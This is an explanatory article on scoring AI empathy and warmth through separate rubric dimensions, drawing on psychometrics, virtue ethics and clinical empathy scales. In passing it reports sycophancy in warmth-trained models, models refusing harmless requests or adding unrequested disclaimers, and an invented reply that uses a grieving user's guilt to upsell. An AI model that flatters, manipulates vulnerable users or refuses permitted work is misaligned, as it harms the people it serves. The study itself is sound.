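# Splitting character virtues into separately rated dimensions for AI evaluation

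## Why evaluators split a virtue, and the terms needed to judge the split

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice and company as well as for answers. Developers and researchers have therefore begun to score the character of these models, including how empathetic, warm and wise they are. Some developers also train models to have such qualities. Askell and Carlsmith give the aim as "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company Anthropic wants in its Claude models. A virtue in this sense is a broad quality of character. An evaluator can give it a single overall score or split it into parts and rate each part separately.

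### Two replies with the same score

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her father moved into a care home on Tuesday. Everyone tells her it was the right decision, but years ago she promised him she would never send him to one. Tonight she found his reading glasses on the kitchen table and could not bring herself to put them away.

One possible reply is: "You feel guilty because you promised him this would not happen. Guilt is common among relatives after a move into residential care." Another is: "Oh, I'm so sorry, what a week you've had. I'm really glad you wrote. It must be such a relief to know he's safe, and you deserve a proper rest now." The first reply identifies her feeling accurately but is impersonal. The second is warm, but it responds to a relief she never mentioned and probably does not feel.

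A rater is the person or model that gives a rating, such as an expert, a paid crowdworker, a patient, a user or another model. A rater asked for an overall empathy score from 1 to 5 could reasonably give both replies a 3. If the same rater scores understanding and warmth separately, the accurate reply might get 5 for understanding and 1 for warmth, and the warm reply the reverse. Understanding and warmth are then dimensions, which are separately rated parts of the virtue, and the four numbers are sub-scores.

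A construct is the quality that an evaluator wants a score to represent. The term comes from psychological testing, where the standard handbook, AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, lists depression and self-esteem among its examples in the chapter *Validity*. Evaluators can't measure self-esteem directly, as they can height, and the same is true of a chatbot's empathy. They have only scores, and have to argue from those scores to a conclusion about the construct.

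Raters work from a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared four rubrics for empathy. Raters using one of them, EPITOME, judge on a three-point scale whether a response expresses warmth or concern, whether it tries to explore the person's experiences and feelings, and whether it communicates an understanding of them. Neither reply to the woman asks her anything, so both would get the lowest mark for exploring, a shared fault that their scores of 3 didn't show.

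The wording of a scale also matters. On EPITOME's question about understanding, a rater could in good faith give the warm reply a high mark, because it does communicate an understanding of her feelings, even though that understanding is mistaken. An anchor, which is a description or example that fixes what one point on the scale means, can prevent this. For example, the top mark could be for naming a feeling that the user's message supports, and the bottom mark for naming one that the message contradicts. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for scoring with rubrics, treats the labels on answer options as anchors and adds the rule that each criterion should measure a single construct.

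The rater is increasingly a language model, called an LLM judge. The evaluator gives it the conversation, the reply and the rubric, and it returns a number. This is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. Much of the difficulty with split scores comes from trusting those numbers too readily.

### What a split promises

The clearest benefit of sub-scores is that they help a developer see what to fix. Two overall scores of 3 show only that both replies are mediocre. The sub-scores show that the model that wrote the accurate reply needs a better manner, while the other misreads people, which more kindness won't fix.

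Splitting a virtue can also show where raters disagree. Kumar and colleagues had three experts answer 21 questions, drawn from the four rubrics, about 200 real conversations in which one person brought a problem and another offered support. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large gaps more than small ones. Pairs of experts scored .74 to .84 on whether a response explored the person's feelings, but .26 to .62 on whether it communicated understanding. Kumar and colleagues attributed the difference to visible markers, since raters can see a question in the text but have to infer understanding. Untrained raters can disagree even more. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive. One crowdworker marked it as validating, another as encouraging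 the person to say more, another as demonstrating understanding, and only one as dismissive.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, found a similar unevenness. Two experts agreed closely on a dimension called Soothe (.80), fairly well on Reframe (.69) and much less on Endorse (.40). The comparison covered only 60 cases, and the interval around the lowest figure runs from .04 to .64, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an evaluator with these numbers knows which criterion to rewrite, while one with only an overall score would know just that the experts differ.

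Separate ratings also make trade-offs visible. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to answer more warmly, then tested them on factual questions, including medical ones. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, much like the case of the woman with the reading glasses. Three of the models were also retrained to be cold and did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining in general is unlikely to be the cause. A single character score that gave enough weight to warmth would have gone up while the answers got worse.

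That result concerns warmth, which is only part of empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared automatic empathy scorers with human judgements about which of two responses was more empathetic. All six scorers tested agreed with people substantially better than an earlier, warmth-oriented score did. Evaluators who use a warmth score to measure empathy may therefore blame empathy as a whole for a problem that comes from one part of it.

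The last promise is a more specific training signal. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards the ones that score higher. If both replies to the woman earn a 3, the training has no basis for preferring either. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, built the score from three dimensions: cognitive empathy (understanding the user's view of things), affective empathy (recognising and validating the emotion) and proactive empathy (strengthening the user's ability to move forward). A separate model wrote fresh criteria and set fresh weights for the three at every turn of the conversation. They then tested the trained models on SentientBench, which uses simulated users:

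| Training score | Result on SentientBench |
|---|---|
| One number from an existing reward model | 22.9 |
| Three dimensions, criteria and weights from a generator not yet trained on human preferences | 28.2 |
| Three dimensions, fixed criteria, adaptive weights | 41.6 |
| Three dimensions, adaptive criteria, equal weights | 64.2 |
| Three dimensions, adaptive criteria and weights | 91.4 |

The top and bottom rows differ in more than the split, because the single number came from a different method, so comparing them doesn't prove that splitting works. The version in the 28.2 row already had all three dimensions, and it barely beat the single number. Most of the gain seems to have come from better criteria and weights, with the split only providing the dimensions they applied to.

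Of the two invented replies, the accurate one scores 5 for understanding and 1 on the other dimension, and the warm one scores the reverse. With equal weights, both average 3, so training on the average still favors neither. If the evaluator gives understanding 70% of the weight for this particular message, the accurate reply scores 3.8 and the warm one 2.2.

### How several numbers can be one impression

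Splitting a virtue is useful only if the sub-scores carry separate information, and they may not. Several scores can reflect the same impression. For example, a rater who likes the tone of the warm reply might give it 5 for warmth, and then give it 4 for understanding because they still like the tone.

The usual warning sign is a high correlation. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A value of 1 means they move perfectly in step, 0 means they show no such tendency, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges compare answers to difficult chatbot queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Although these criteria differ in meaning, the correlation was above .93 for most pairs. The queries were not specifically about character, but understanding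 and warmth are closer in meaning than safety and style are, so there is little reason to expect judges to separate them more easily.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem among experts. One of their four rubrics, Perceived Empathy, has nine questions, including how far a response would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The experts also agreed fairly well on many of these questions, which makes the redundancy easy to miss. A chart with nine bars for one model therefore appears to show nine separate findings, and an average of the nine scores counts much the same judgement repeatedly.

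Halo is the effect of a rater's general impression, or impression of one quality, on their ratings of other qualities. Psychologists have written about it since 1920, and it is the obvious explanation when sub-scores correlate, but not the only one. People who listen well often speak kindly too, and the same may be true of models. In that case the correlation is real overlap, meaning that it exists in the replies regardless of who rates them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of machine essay scoring, reports that trained human raters' scores for different traits of the same essays correlated at .54 to .74. It notes that such correlations do not establish halo by themselves, because good writers tend to be good at several things at once.

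### Reliability and validity

Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as consistency across different occasions, editions of a test or raters. A claim of reliability means little unless the reader knows which of these it covers. Two kinds matter most for LLM judges. Repeated-run reliability is one judge's agreement with itself when it rates the same reply again, and between-rater reliability is the agreement of different judges or people. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured both and found 86% agreement for the same judge across repeated trials, at a setting that lets its output vary, and 76% between different judges. A developer who reruns one judge ten times and gets a steady 4 for the warm reply's understanding does not know whether another judge would give it a 2. Educational testing conventionally counts differences between qualified raters as error, just like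 random variation (AERA, *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, 2014).

Both judges could also agree on a score and be wrong. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the idea for psychology. Construct validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score, and *Validity* calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. The warm reply's 4 might be good evidence that the reply sounds caring but poor evidence that it shows an understanding of her.

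Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that is merely steady to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They gave seven LLM judges pairs of scientific claims that differed by a small edit. When the edit changed only the wording, the judges correctly kept their verdicts in 94.5% of cases. When it made the claim overreach its evidence, which the judges were supposed to detect, they changed their verdicts in only 31.9%. Overclaiming in science is very different from empathy, but the same check fits the warm reply. An evaluator could change "relief" to "guilt", keep the tone the same, and see whether the score for understanding rises.

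Evidence for construct validity comes partly from comparing measures. Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same thing, such as an LLM judge's score for understanding and the woman's own report of whether the reply had grasped what she felt. Discriminant evidence is divergence between measures of different things, such as understanding and warmth. Campbell and Fiske (1959) required both in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, and argued that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. They also wanted convergent evidence to come from methods as different as possible, since similar methods can share a fault.

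In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and researchers also measured those traits with a word-association test. The children's ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, but the two measures of the same trait never correlated above .16. The ratings clearly had something in common, but there was almost no evidence that it was any of the four traits.

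With more than a handful of dimensions, comparing correlations pair by pair becomes unwieldy. Factor analysis finds how few underlying variables can account for the correlations among many ratings. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the simplest form for tests of AI models, in which each score is a weighted mixture of a few unobserved variables plus error. Suppose an evaluator has ratings of several hundred replies for understanding, warmth, exploring and the rest. If a single variable accounts for much of the variation in all these ratings, it is a general factor, and the case for reporting every sub-score separately is weak. Factor analysis cannot show whether that variable comes from the replies or from the rater, so it cannot distinguish real overlap from halo.

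### The order of work

The steps of a split depend on one another, and the order matters more than it may seem.

1. State the claim. *Validity* has validation begin with an explicit statement of how the evaluator means to interpret the scores. "The model recognises what a distressed user feels" and "distressed users feel better after talking to it" are different claims, and the warm reply might do well on the latter.
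2. Choose the parts that the claim needs, and say how each differs from its neighbours.
3. Write the criteria and anchors for each part, with cases like the two replies in mind, where one quality is high and the other low.
4. Collect ratings from more than one rater and over more than one run, so that both kinds of reliability are open to inspection.
5. Test whether the dimensions separate, and whether any overlap lies in the replies or in the raters.
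6. Decide what to report, which may turn out to be a single number.

An evaluator who collects ratings first, which a cheap LLM judge makes tempting, can always find an explanation afterwards for whatever pattern appears. Working in order still leaves room to go back. *Validity* treats revision as a normal response to new evidence, sometimes of the test and sometimes of the construct it is meant to measure. If ratings of understanding and warmth keep rising and falling together, the fault may lie in a vague anchor, which the evaluator can rewrite, or in the assumption that this set of replies contains two qualities to measure.

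## Deciding what the score claims and whether the virtue has parts

Before writing any criteria, an evaluator has to decide what the score describes and how the parts relate to the whole virtue. "This model is empathetic" can describe a reply, a user's experience, a pattern of behaviour or something inside the model. How the parts relate to the whole determines whether a correlation between sub-scores is reassuring or worrying. Some philosophers argue that a virtue has no parts that anyone could rate separately. Their arguments affect what the criteria should contain, even if the evaluator decides to rate parts separately.

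### What an empathy score can be about

The most modest claim is only about the text of a reply, for example that it names the feeling in the message from the woman who found her father's reading glasses. Agreement among several raters can support this claim, as long as their criteria describe naming a feeling and not just sounding kind. The evaluator doesn't need to ask the woman anything, but the claim covers only the replies that people or judges rated.

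Whether she felt understood is a separate question, and the evidence has to come from her or from users like her. Outside raters can guess, but their guesses need checking against users' own reports, much as physicians' ratings of their own empathy need checking against their patients' ratings.

A developer usually wants to know how the model tends to behave, which goes beyond either of these. That is a claim about replies nobody has seen yet, so it needs a sample of situations, including other losses, other moods, angry users and long conversations, with several runs of each. A hundred replies to the care-home message would show how consistently the model answers that message, but very little about how it would answer a teenager who has just failed an exam.

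The most ambitious claim is that the model has an inner trait of empathy that causes this behaviour. Psychologists call such an unobserved cause a latent variable. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a consistent reading of the usual statistical models requires realism, the assumption that the variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. Consistent behaviour alone can't establish that such a trait exists. An evaluator would need to find the supposed trait, change it, and show that behaviour changes with it across situations. Most developers don't need this claim, and it is tempting mainly when they worry about situations they can't test.

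### Asking the model about itself

Giving the model a personality questionnaire is a quicker way to look for support for the last two claims, but earlier studies found that the answers predict behaviour poorly. Those studies used questionnaires written for people, so the human categories might have been at fault. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, ruled out that explanation by writing 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

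Factor analysis of the 240 items that used a plain agreement scale produced five factors, which kept 100 of the items. The factors were nearly identical in the two halves of the data. Contreras then gave the same models 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. Three LLM judges rated all the replies except those from their own developers' models. In addition, 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table gives the correlations between methods across the 25 models.

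| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts, structures, engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
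| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings. The clearest example is guardedness, the factor that people rated most reliably. People could see the difference between cautious and incautious models, but the self-reports didn't reflect it. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Self-reports matched people's ratings best on verbosity, but the interval for that match runs from −.18 to .70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

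Twenty-five models is a small sample, especially when several share a developer, and 20 prompts cover few situations. Noise in the human ratings also limits how high the correlations could go, but that ceiling is still between .55 and .78, and correcting for noise left the correlations for four of the five factors between −.18 and .26. More troublingly, the questionnaire format itself may be responsible for the weak correlations. When Contreras tested the same tendencies with multiple-choice scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire.

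In the responsiveness row, self-report agreed with the LLM judges at .53 but with people at only .18. A comparison of the two automatic measures alone would therefore have looked like decent convergent evidence. The difference between .53 and .18 is suggestive at best, because Contreras did not correct the one significance test (p = .04) for the number of comparisons. It is still a good reason to include human ratings before trusting agreement between automatic measures.

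Self-reports predict behaviour better under narrow conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards one specific behaviour, then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. On tasks involving risk, honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy), the average correlation was .40, about what studies of people find. Broad personality questions predicted nothing. But a model that can still read its own answers may just be staying consistent with them, so the researchers repeated the test in separate conversations, and the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply.

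The sycophantic behaviour itself did not carry over from one conversation to another either, whereas implicit bias carried over almost perfectly and honesty partly. If a quality depends heavily on the immediate prompt, there may be no general tendency to report, and the evaluator should say which situations the score covers. Evaluators should not assume that warmth carries over between conversations as bias did.

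### Effects of a quality, or ingredients of it

The parts of a virtue can relate to the whole in two quite different ways. In reflective measurement, one underlying quality causes all the sub-scores. Each sub-score *x* then depends on the quality *q* plus its own error:

*x*₁ = *a*₁*q* + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *a*₂*q* + *e*₂

Here *a* is the strength of the effect. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sub-scores is *a*₁ × *a*₂. Strengths of .8 and .7 would give a correlation of .56. This model predicts that the sub-scores correlate, so it counts against the model if they don't.

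In formative measurement the arrow points the other way, and the parts jointly make up the whole:

*q* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The weights *w* show how much each part counts. For example, a bereavement and a lost job both add to the stress of a bad year, but nobody expects bereaved people to lose their jobs more often. A correlation of zero between the two would not make either less stressful.

Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) observe that many researchers automatically assume the reflective relation. They also list other possibilities, including that the parts directly influence one another, which seems plausible for empathy. A model that has identified the woman's guilt may use gentler words as a result, so understanding and warmth would correlate without a common quality causing both.

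This choice determines which statistics are meaningful. If one quality causes the sub-scores, it makes sense to calculate internal consistency, which is high when the parts rise and fall together, to run a factor analysis, and to drop a part that doesn't correlate with the others. If the parts are ingredients, low internal consistency isn't a defect, and dropping an uncorrelated part changes what the total means, just as leaving out bereavement would change a measure of stress. The evaluator then has to justify the list of ingredients by argument and base the weights on something other than the sub-scores, such as how well each part predicts whether users felt understood. High correlations between the parts make those weights hard to determine. Agreement between raters on each part matters in both cases.

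Evaluators often cite high internal consistency among sub-scores as a sign of quality, then present each dimension as a separate finding. But if one quality produces all the sub-scores, they are mostly repeated measurements of it, and an average would be enough. A developer who wants to know whether to fix a model's understanding or its manner is treating the two as ingredients of the virtue, or as separate constructs.

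Correlations can't show which model is right. Borsboom (2006) points out that principal components analysis, a common way of reducing many scores to a few, is itself formative. It calculates components from the scores, so it cannot show that a trait produced them. *Formative and Reflective Models* makes a similar point about Rasch analysis, a technique from educational testing, and concludes that evidence of a cause requires manipulation. According to Borsboom and colleagues, even a good reflective model of differences between individuals does not describe a cause within each individual. The five factors Contreras found therefore describe how 25 AI models differ in their answers, but they do not show that Llama 4 Maverick contains a quantity of guardedness.

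An evaluator who claims that the score measures an inner trait needs a reflective model, which treats the dimensions as signs of that trait. If the claim is about the text, it is usually better to treat the dimensions as ingredients, since the evaluator is listing what a good reply has to do.

### Can anyone have one virtue without the others?

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* contains a classic argument against treating virtues separately. It distinguishes natural virtue, a good disposition that even children and animals can have, from virtue in the strict sense. The argument in Book VI, chapters 12 and 13, runs roughly as follows:

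1. Virtue in the strict sense requires practical wisdom, the capacity to see what is worth doing in a particular situation. Without it a good disposition can do harm, as a strong body without sight can stumble badly.
2. Practical wisdom requires good character, because vice distorts a person's view of which ends are worth pursuing.
3. Practical wisdom brings all the virtues with it.
4. So anyone who has one virtue in the strict sense has all of them.

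The third step needs the most support, and McDowell (1979) argues for it in *Virtue and Reason* using the example of kindness. He assumes that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct. Sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong because another person has a right that matters more. A kind person must therefore be able to notice rights and tell when they should prevail, and that ability belongs to fairness. Since considerations of every kind can arise in the same situation, the same reasoning implies that each virtue requires all the others.

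Many philosophers find it hard to believe McDowell's conclusion that nobody can fully possess one virtue without having them all, because there seem to be generous people who are not very brave. Aristotle's answer is that a person can have one natural virtue without the others. A critic can also reject McDowell's assumption that a virtue never leads to wrong action, and say that people sometimes act wrongly out of real kindness. And McDowell's conclusion is only about full possession, so a person could still have some of one virtue and less of another.

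In a rubric, this dispute affects how the top anchor is written. If McDowell is right, the highest mark for kindness has to include its limits, for example "gentle, without hiding anything she has a right to know". Honesty then affects the kindness score, and the two dimensions will correlate partly because of the wording. The anchor can describe gentleness alone, and leave conflicts to another dimension, if his critics are right. A developer can then tell more easily which trait is weak, though "gentleness" would be a more accurate label for the dimension than "kindness".

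McDowell's view allows sorting replies in this way, since he thinks we use the names of the virtues to mark similarities and differences among the products of a single sensitivity. But it rules out reading the sub-scores as measurements of independent traits.

### Can anyone write a virtue down?

McDowell's other objection applies to written criteria of any kind. He argues that however subtle the criteria, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to an author whose views have not changed. He rejects the common picture in which a kind person deduces what to do from a general principle and the facts of the case. If that picture were right, a careful enough author could put the principle into a rubric.

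McDowell argues that a kind person's judgements can be consistent without following a rule, and borrows an example from Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 gets every answer right up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. The earlier answers did not rule this out. Even in arithmetic, McDowell argues, going on in the same way depends on a shared human sense of what is similar to what, and kindness needs no firmer foundation. A kind person notices which fact matters. For example, they might miss a pleasant party because a friend is in trouble and open to being comforted, although other facts about the evening could have moved them instead.

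One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* quotes from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, is that virtue words themselves provide usable rules, and that even toddlers can know how to follow "Be kind to your brother". This is true, but the child already has to know what counts as kind, which is what raters disagree about.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, give a more useful reply. They argue that if judgements of kindness resist codification, so do judgements of what is good or right, and that the difficulty is no evidence about whether kindness can be analysed. Likewise, a rater who gives one overall empathy rating will meet as many unforeseen cases as a rater who gives five sub-scores, so McDowell's point is no argument for the overall score.

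McDowell's view does count against fixed checklists, because he says that any statement of how to live will consist of approximate generalisations, with examples that rely on the hearer to see how to continue. A rubric can work that way too, if it explains the purpose of each dimension, gives contrasting examples, and lets raters depart from the wording when they record why. Someone who thinks virtue is codifiable would treat each departure as a gap in the rubric to fill, while McDowell would expect new gaps to keep appearing. In the earlier SentientBench results, criteria written afresh at each turn scored far above fixed ones. This fits his view, but a test with simulated users is far from settling the question.

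### Can anyone separate the description from the praise?

Philosophers call words such as "kind", "cruel" and "courageous" thick, because they both describe and evaluate. Words such as "good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate and describe very little. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, describes thick concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding": the facts determine whether they apply, and their applying often gives someone a reason to act. The objection is that these two sides do not come apart. In the reconstruction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives of McDowell's version, it has two premises:

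1. If a concept such as kindness split into a neutral description that fits exactly the same cases plus an evaluation, a person could learn which cases it covers without understanding what the evaluation is for.
2. Nobody can do this well enough to handle new cases.
3. So the concept does not split in that way.

Williams adds that an observer can follow a community's use of such a word without sharing its values, but must grasp, at least in imagination, why the community cares.

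Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can apply these concepts without evaluating, but they deny that an analysis needs a description that picks out the cases by itself. They offer two kinds of analysis that don't need one. In the first, the description gives only the general type of feature that matters. Calling a distribution "just" means that it is good because of something about how it distributes things, and people can still disagree about whether that something is equality or merit. In the second, the description includes a second evaluation. A courageous act is good and involves accepting harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm. It takes a judgement about what is worth dying for to see that the Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous and that someone who dies to save a nickel from a robber is not.

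Defenders of the objection can reply that the inner judgement still depends on the virtue, so we can learn which goals are good in the relevant way only if we already understand courage. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible because it would mean a person could know that a goal was worth dying for without knowing whether it was worth sticking to despite distractions. They claim only to have answered one influential argument, and that seems right. Whether thick concepts can always be analysed remains open.

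Both sides rule out the simplest kind of rubric, which counts features instead of judging them. Contreras tried counting refusal phrases as an objective measure of guardedness, but the count correlated negatively with people's ratings (−.42). Another word list might do better. But even length, which is about as easy to count as a feature can be, correlated at only .44 with people's verbosity ratings, compared with .87 for the LLM judges' ratings. The LLM judges seem to have given something close to a neutral description of length, while people judged whether the extra words were wanted.

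Elstein and Hurka's approach suggests stating the value judgment explicitly in the criterion. A criterion for validation could read "supports a feeling that is reasonable in her situation". Raters would then know that they have to judge what is reasonable, and the evaluator could see whether they disagree about that or about the text. Someone who thinks description and evaluation are inseparable would doubt that this adds much, and would put the effort into choosing raters who understand what validation is for.

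### Manipulation, and kindness that misses the point

A third reply to the woman might be: "You promised him, and tonight it feels as though you broke your word. I'm so sorry. Families on our premium plan tell us the guilt gets lighter." It identifies her feeling exactly, and she may even feel understood, but it uses that feeling to sell her the premium plan. A rater might honestly give it 5 for understanding and 4 for warmth. The average is 4.5, well above the 3 that each of the original replies earned.

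The *Nicomachean Ethics* calls this ability cleverness, the power to achieve whatever goal a person has set. It is admirable only when the goal is. On this view, the 5 for understanding is a correct score for a capacity that a developer would want to know about, but that capacity is not part of a virtue. Elstein and Hurka's second kind of analysis gives a similar result if empathy includes using one's understanding of another person's feelings for that person's good.

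Adding a third dimension to rate that purpose doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator still averages the scores. If the sales pitch gets 1 on that dimension and the two original replies get 4, all three replies average 3.3. The purpose has to be a condition, so that a reply that exploits her fails whatever its other scores are. The sub-scores can remain separate, but their sum doesn't measure the virtue.

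The warm reply that congratulated her on her relief is an easier case for splitting, because a 5 for warmth and a 1 for understanding describe it well. Aristotle would recognise it as natural virtue without understanding. McDowell, who describes kindness as a proper attentiveness to others' feelings, would probably say that the reply isn't kind, because it attends to a feeling she doesn't have. An evaluator can accept that and keep the dimension by calling it "warm manner", since a 5 for "kindness" would credit the model with noticing something it missed.

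## What clinical empathy scales show about splitting empathy

Researchers in medicine and counselling have scored empathy for more than sixty years, often in parts. The ratings come from clinicians themselves, their patients, or observers of recordings. The number of parts researchers find varies a good deal and tends to differ with the type of rater. The raters probably account for some of that pattern, but much of it comes from how researchers worded the questions and analysed the answers.

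### Who rates whom

The Jefferson Scale of Empathy is a self-report questionnaire for medical students and clinicians. Hojat and LaNoue (2014), in *Exploration and confirmation of the latent variable structure of the Jefferson scale*, define empathy as mainly an understanding of the patient's experience, combined with the capacity to communicate that understanding and an intention to help. They call feeling the patient's pain sympathy, and keep it separate because they think too much of it clouds clinical judgement. Respondents rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 7, such as "Patients feel better when their physicians understand their feelings." For ten of the statements, such as "Attention to patients' emotions is not important in history taking", agreement indicates less empathy, so researchers reverse those scores before calculating the total.

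Most statements in the student version are opinions about physicians in general. A student can agree that doctors should try to stand in their patients' shoes without ever doing it. The version for practising clinicians is more personal ("My patients feel better when I understand their feelings"), but it still depends on the clinician's own view.

Patients use the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure to rate their doctor from poor to excellent on ten items, including really listening, fully understanding their concerns, showing care and compassion, explaining things clearly and making a plan of action with them. This goes well beyond the Jefferson definition, since a doctor can explain a treatment clearly without understanding how the patient feels about it. The Jefferson scale also has a companion for patients, the Jefferson Scale of Patient's Perceptions of Physician Empathy.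 *Assessing medical student empathy in a family medicine clinical test* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2015) labels the patient scale's five items emotions, concerned, perspective, daily life and understanding.

The psychologist Charles Truax designed his Accurate Empathy Scale, from 1961, for observers, who listen to a few minutes of recorded therapy and place the therapist at one of nine stages. At the lowest stage, according to *Accurate Empathy Scale*, a short description of the instrument, the therapist seems "completely unaware of even the most conspicuous of the client's feelings". The scale grew out of Carl Rogers's theory that therapy succeeds when the therapist is empathic, warm and genuine. For Rogers, empathy meant sensing another person's hurt or pleasure as that person does, without losing the awareness that it is only "as if" it were one's own. Researchers rated warmth and genuineness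 on separate scales, so empathy was already one dimension of how the therapist related to the client.

### The Jefferson scale's three parts

Researchers usually report three parts for the Jefferson scale: perspective-taking, compassionate care, and walking in the patient's shoes. Hojat, who helped develop the scale, and LaNoue acknowledge that its developers did not write the items with three underlying variables in mind. Researchers used factor analysis to group the items, then named the groups.

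Hojat and LaNoue checked the structure using answers from 2,612 students who entered Jefferson Medical College between 2002 and 2012. They ran an exploratory analysis, which looks for groups of items that correlate, on the first 1,380 students. They ran a confirmatory analysis, which tests how well a structure chosen in advance reproduces the correlations, on the other 1,232. Using separate students is good practice because a structure will usually fit the data that suggested it. The exploratory analysis found three factors, which accounted for 23%, 8% and 7% of the variation in the answers. In the confirmatory analysis, the three-factor model met some of the usual standards of fit and missed others.

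However, the "walking in the patient's shoes" factor consists of only two items, both about how difficult it is to see things from patients' perspectives. The confirmatory model initially gave one of these items a negative error variance, which is impossible, so the researchers fixed it at zero. They compared this model with a two-factor version that left both items out, and with what they label a one-factor model. But the one-factor column has 190 degrees of freedom, which matches a model in which the 20 items are uncorrelated. A true one-factor model would have 170. The study therefore does not show whether one factor would have been enough.

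The groups also divide exactly by wording, with all ten positive statements under perspective-taking and all ten reversed statements under the other two factors. For example, the statement that understanding the emotional state of patients and their families is an important part of the relationship counts towards perspective-taking. The statement that understanding their feelings does not influence treatment counts towards compassionate care, although its subject is nearly the same.

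Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others misread negatives. Either habit makes answers to statements worded in the same direction correlate. The scale's developers mixed positively and negatively worded statements so that the tendency to agree would not inflate the total, but mixing them can create factors that have nothing to do with empathy.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Tavakol, Dennick and Tavakol (2011), in *Psychometric properties and confirmatory factor analysis of the Jefferson Scale*, analysed answers from 853 students at the University of Nottingham and also found three factors. The largest, which they called compassionate care, had five positive and five reversed statements. In the Jefferson data, all five positive statements belong to the perspective-taking factor, including the item most closely tied to it. Of the other ten items, four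 formed the Nottingham perspective-taking factor, three formed a factor the researchers named emotional detachment, and three didn't fit any factor.

The two smaller factors were also very noisy. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, was .44 for perspective-taking and .37 for emotional detachment, below the .70 that Tavakol and colleagues had set as acceptable. Such noise can make dimensions look more separate than they are. The students' sub-scores for compassionate care and perspective-taking correlated at only .38, but the confirmatory model, which allows for measurement error, estimated the correlation at .75.

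Studies still most often find three factors, in countries from Mexico to Japan. The exceptions that Hojat and LaNoue list include two factors in 187 pharmacy students (Fjortoft and colleagues), two in 330 Australian paramedic students (Williams and colleagues), and four in 130 dental students (Sherman and Cramer). They also list four factors for Preusche and Wagner-Menghin's study of 516 Austrian medical students, but *The direct and indirect effects of clinical empathy on well-being* (MacArthur, Stacey and colleagues, 2021) cites the same study as finding five.

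Some of this variety comes from the analysts' choices. Hojat and LaNoue kept three factors partly to make their results comparable with earlier ones. They assigned items to factors with loadings (the strength of an item's link to a factor) as low as .25, whereas Tavakol and colleagues required .40. *Medical students' preclinical service-learning experience and its effects on empathy*, which used a Chinese translation, required .5 and dropped two items. Only 8 of the 20 items would have met that threshold in the Jefferson data.

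Studies use the same sub-score names for different contents, so comparing sub-scores by name across them may mean comparing different things. *Humanistic care competency among standardized residency training physicians and refresher doctor* reports the three familiar sub-scores with seven, seven and six items. *Personality disorder functioning styles and empathy in trainee nurses* defines "walking in the patient's shoes" as feeling what the patient feels, although both of that sub-score's items in the Jefferson data are about perspective.

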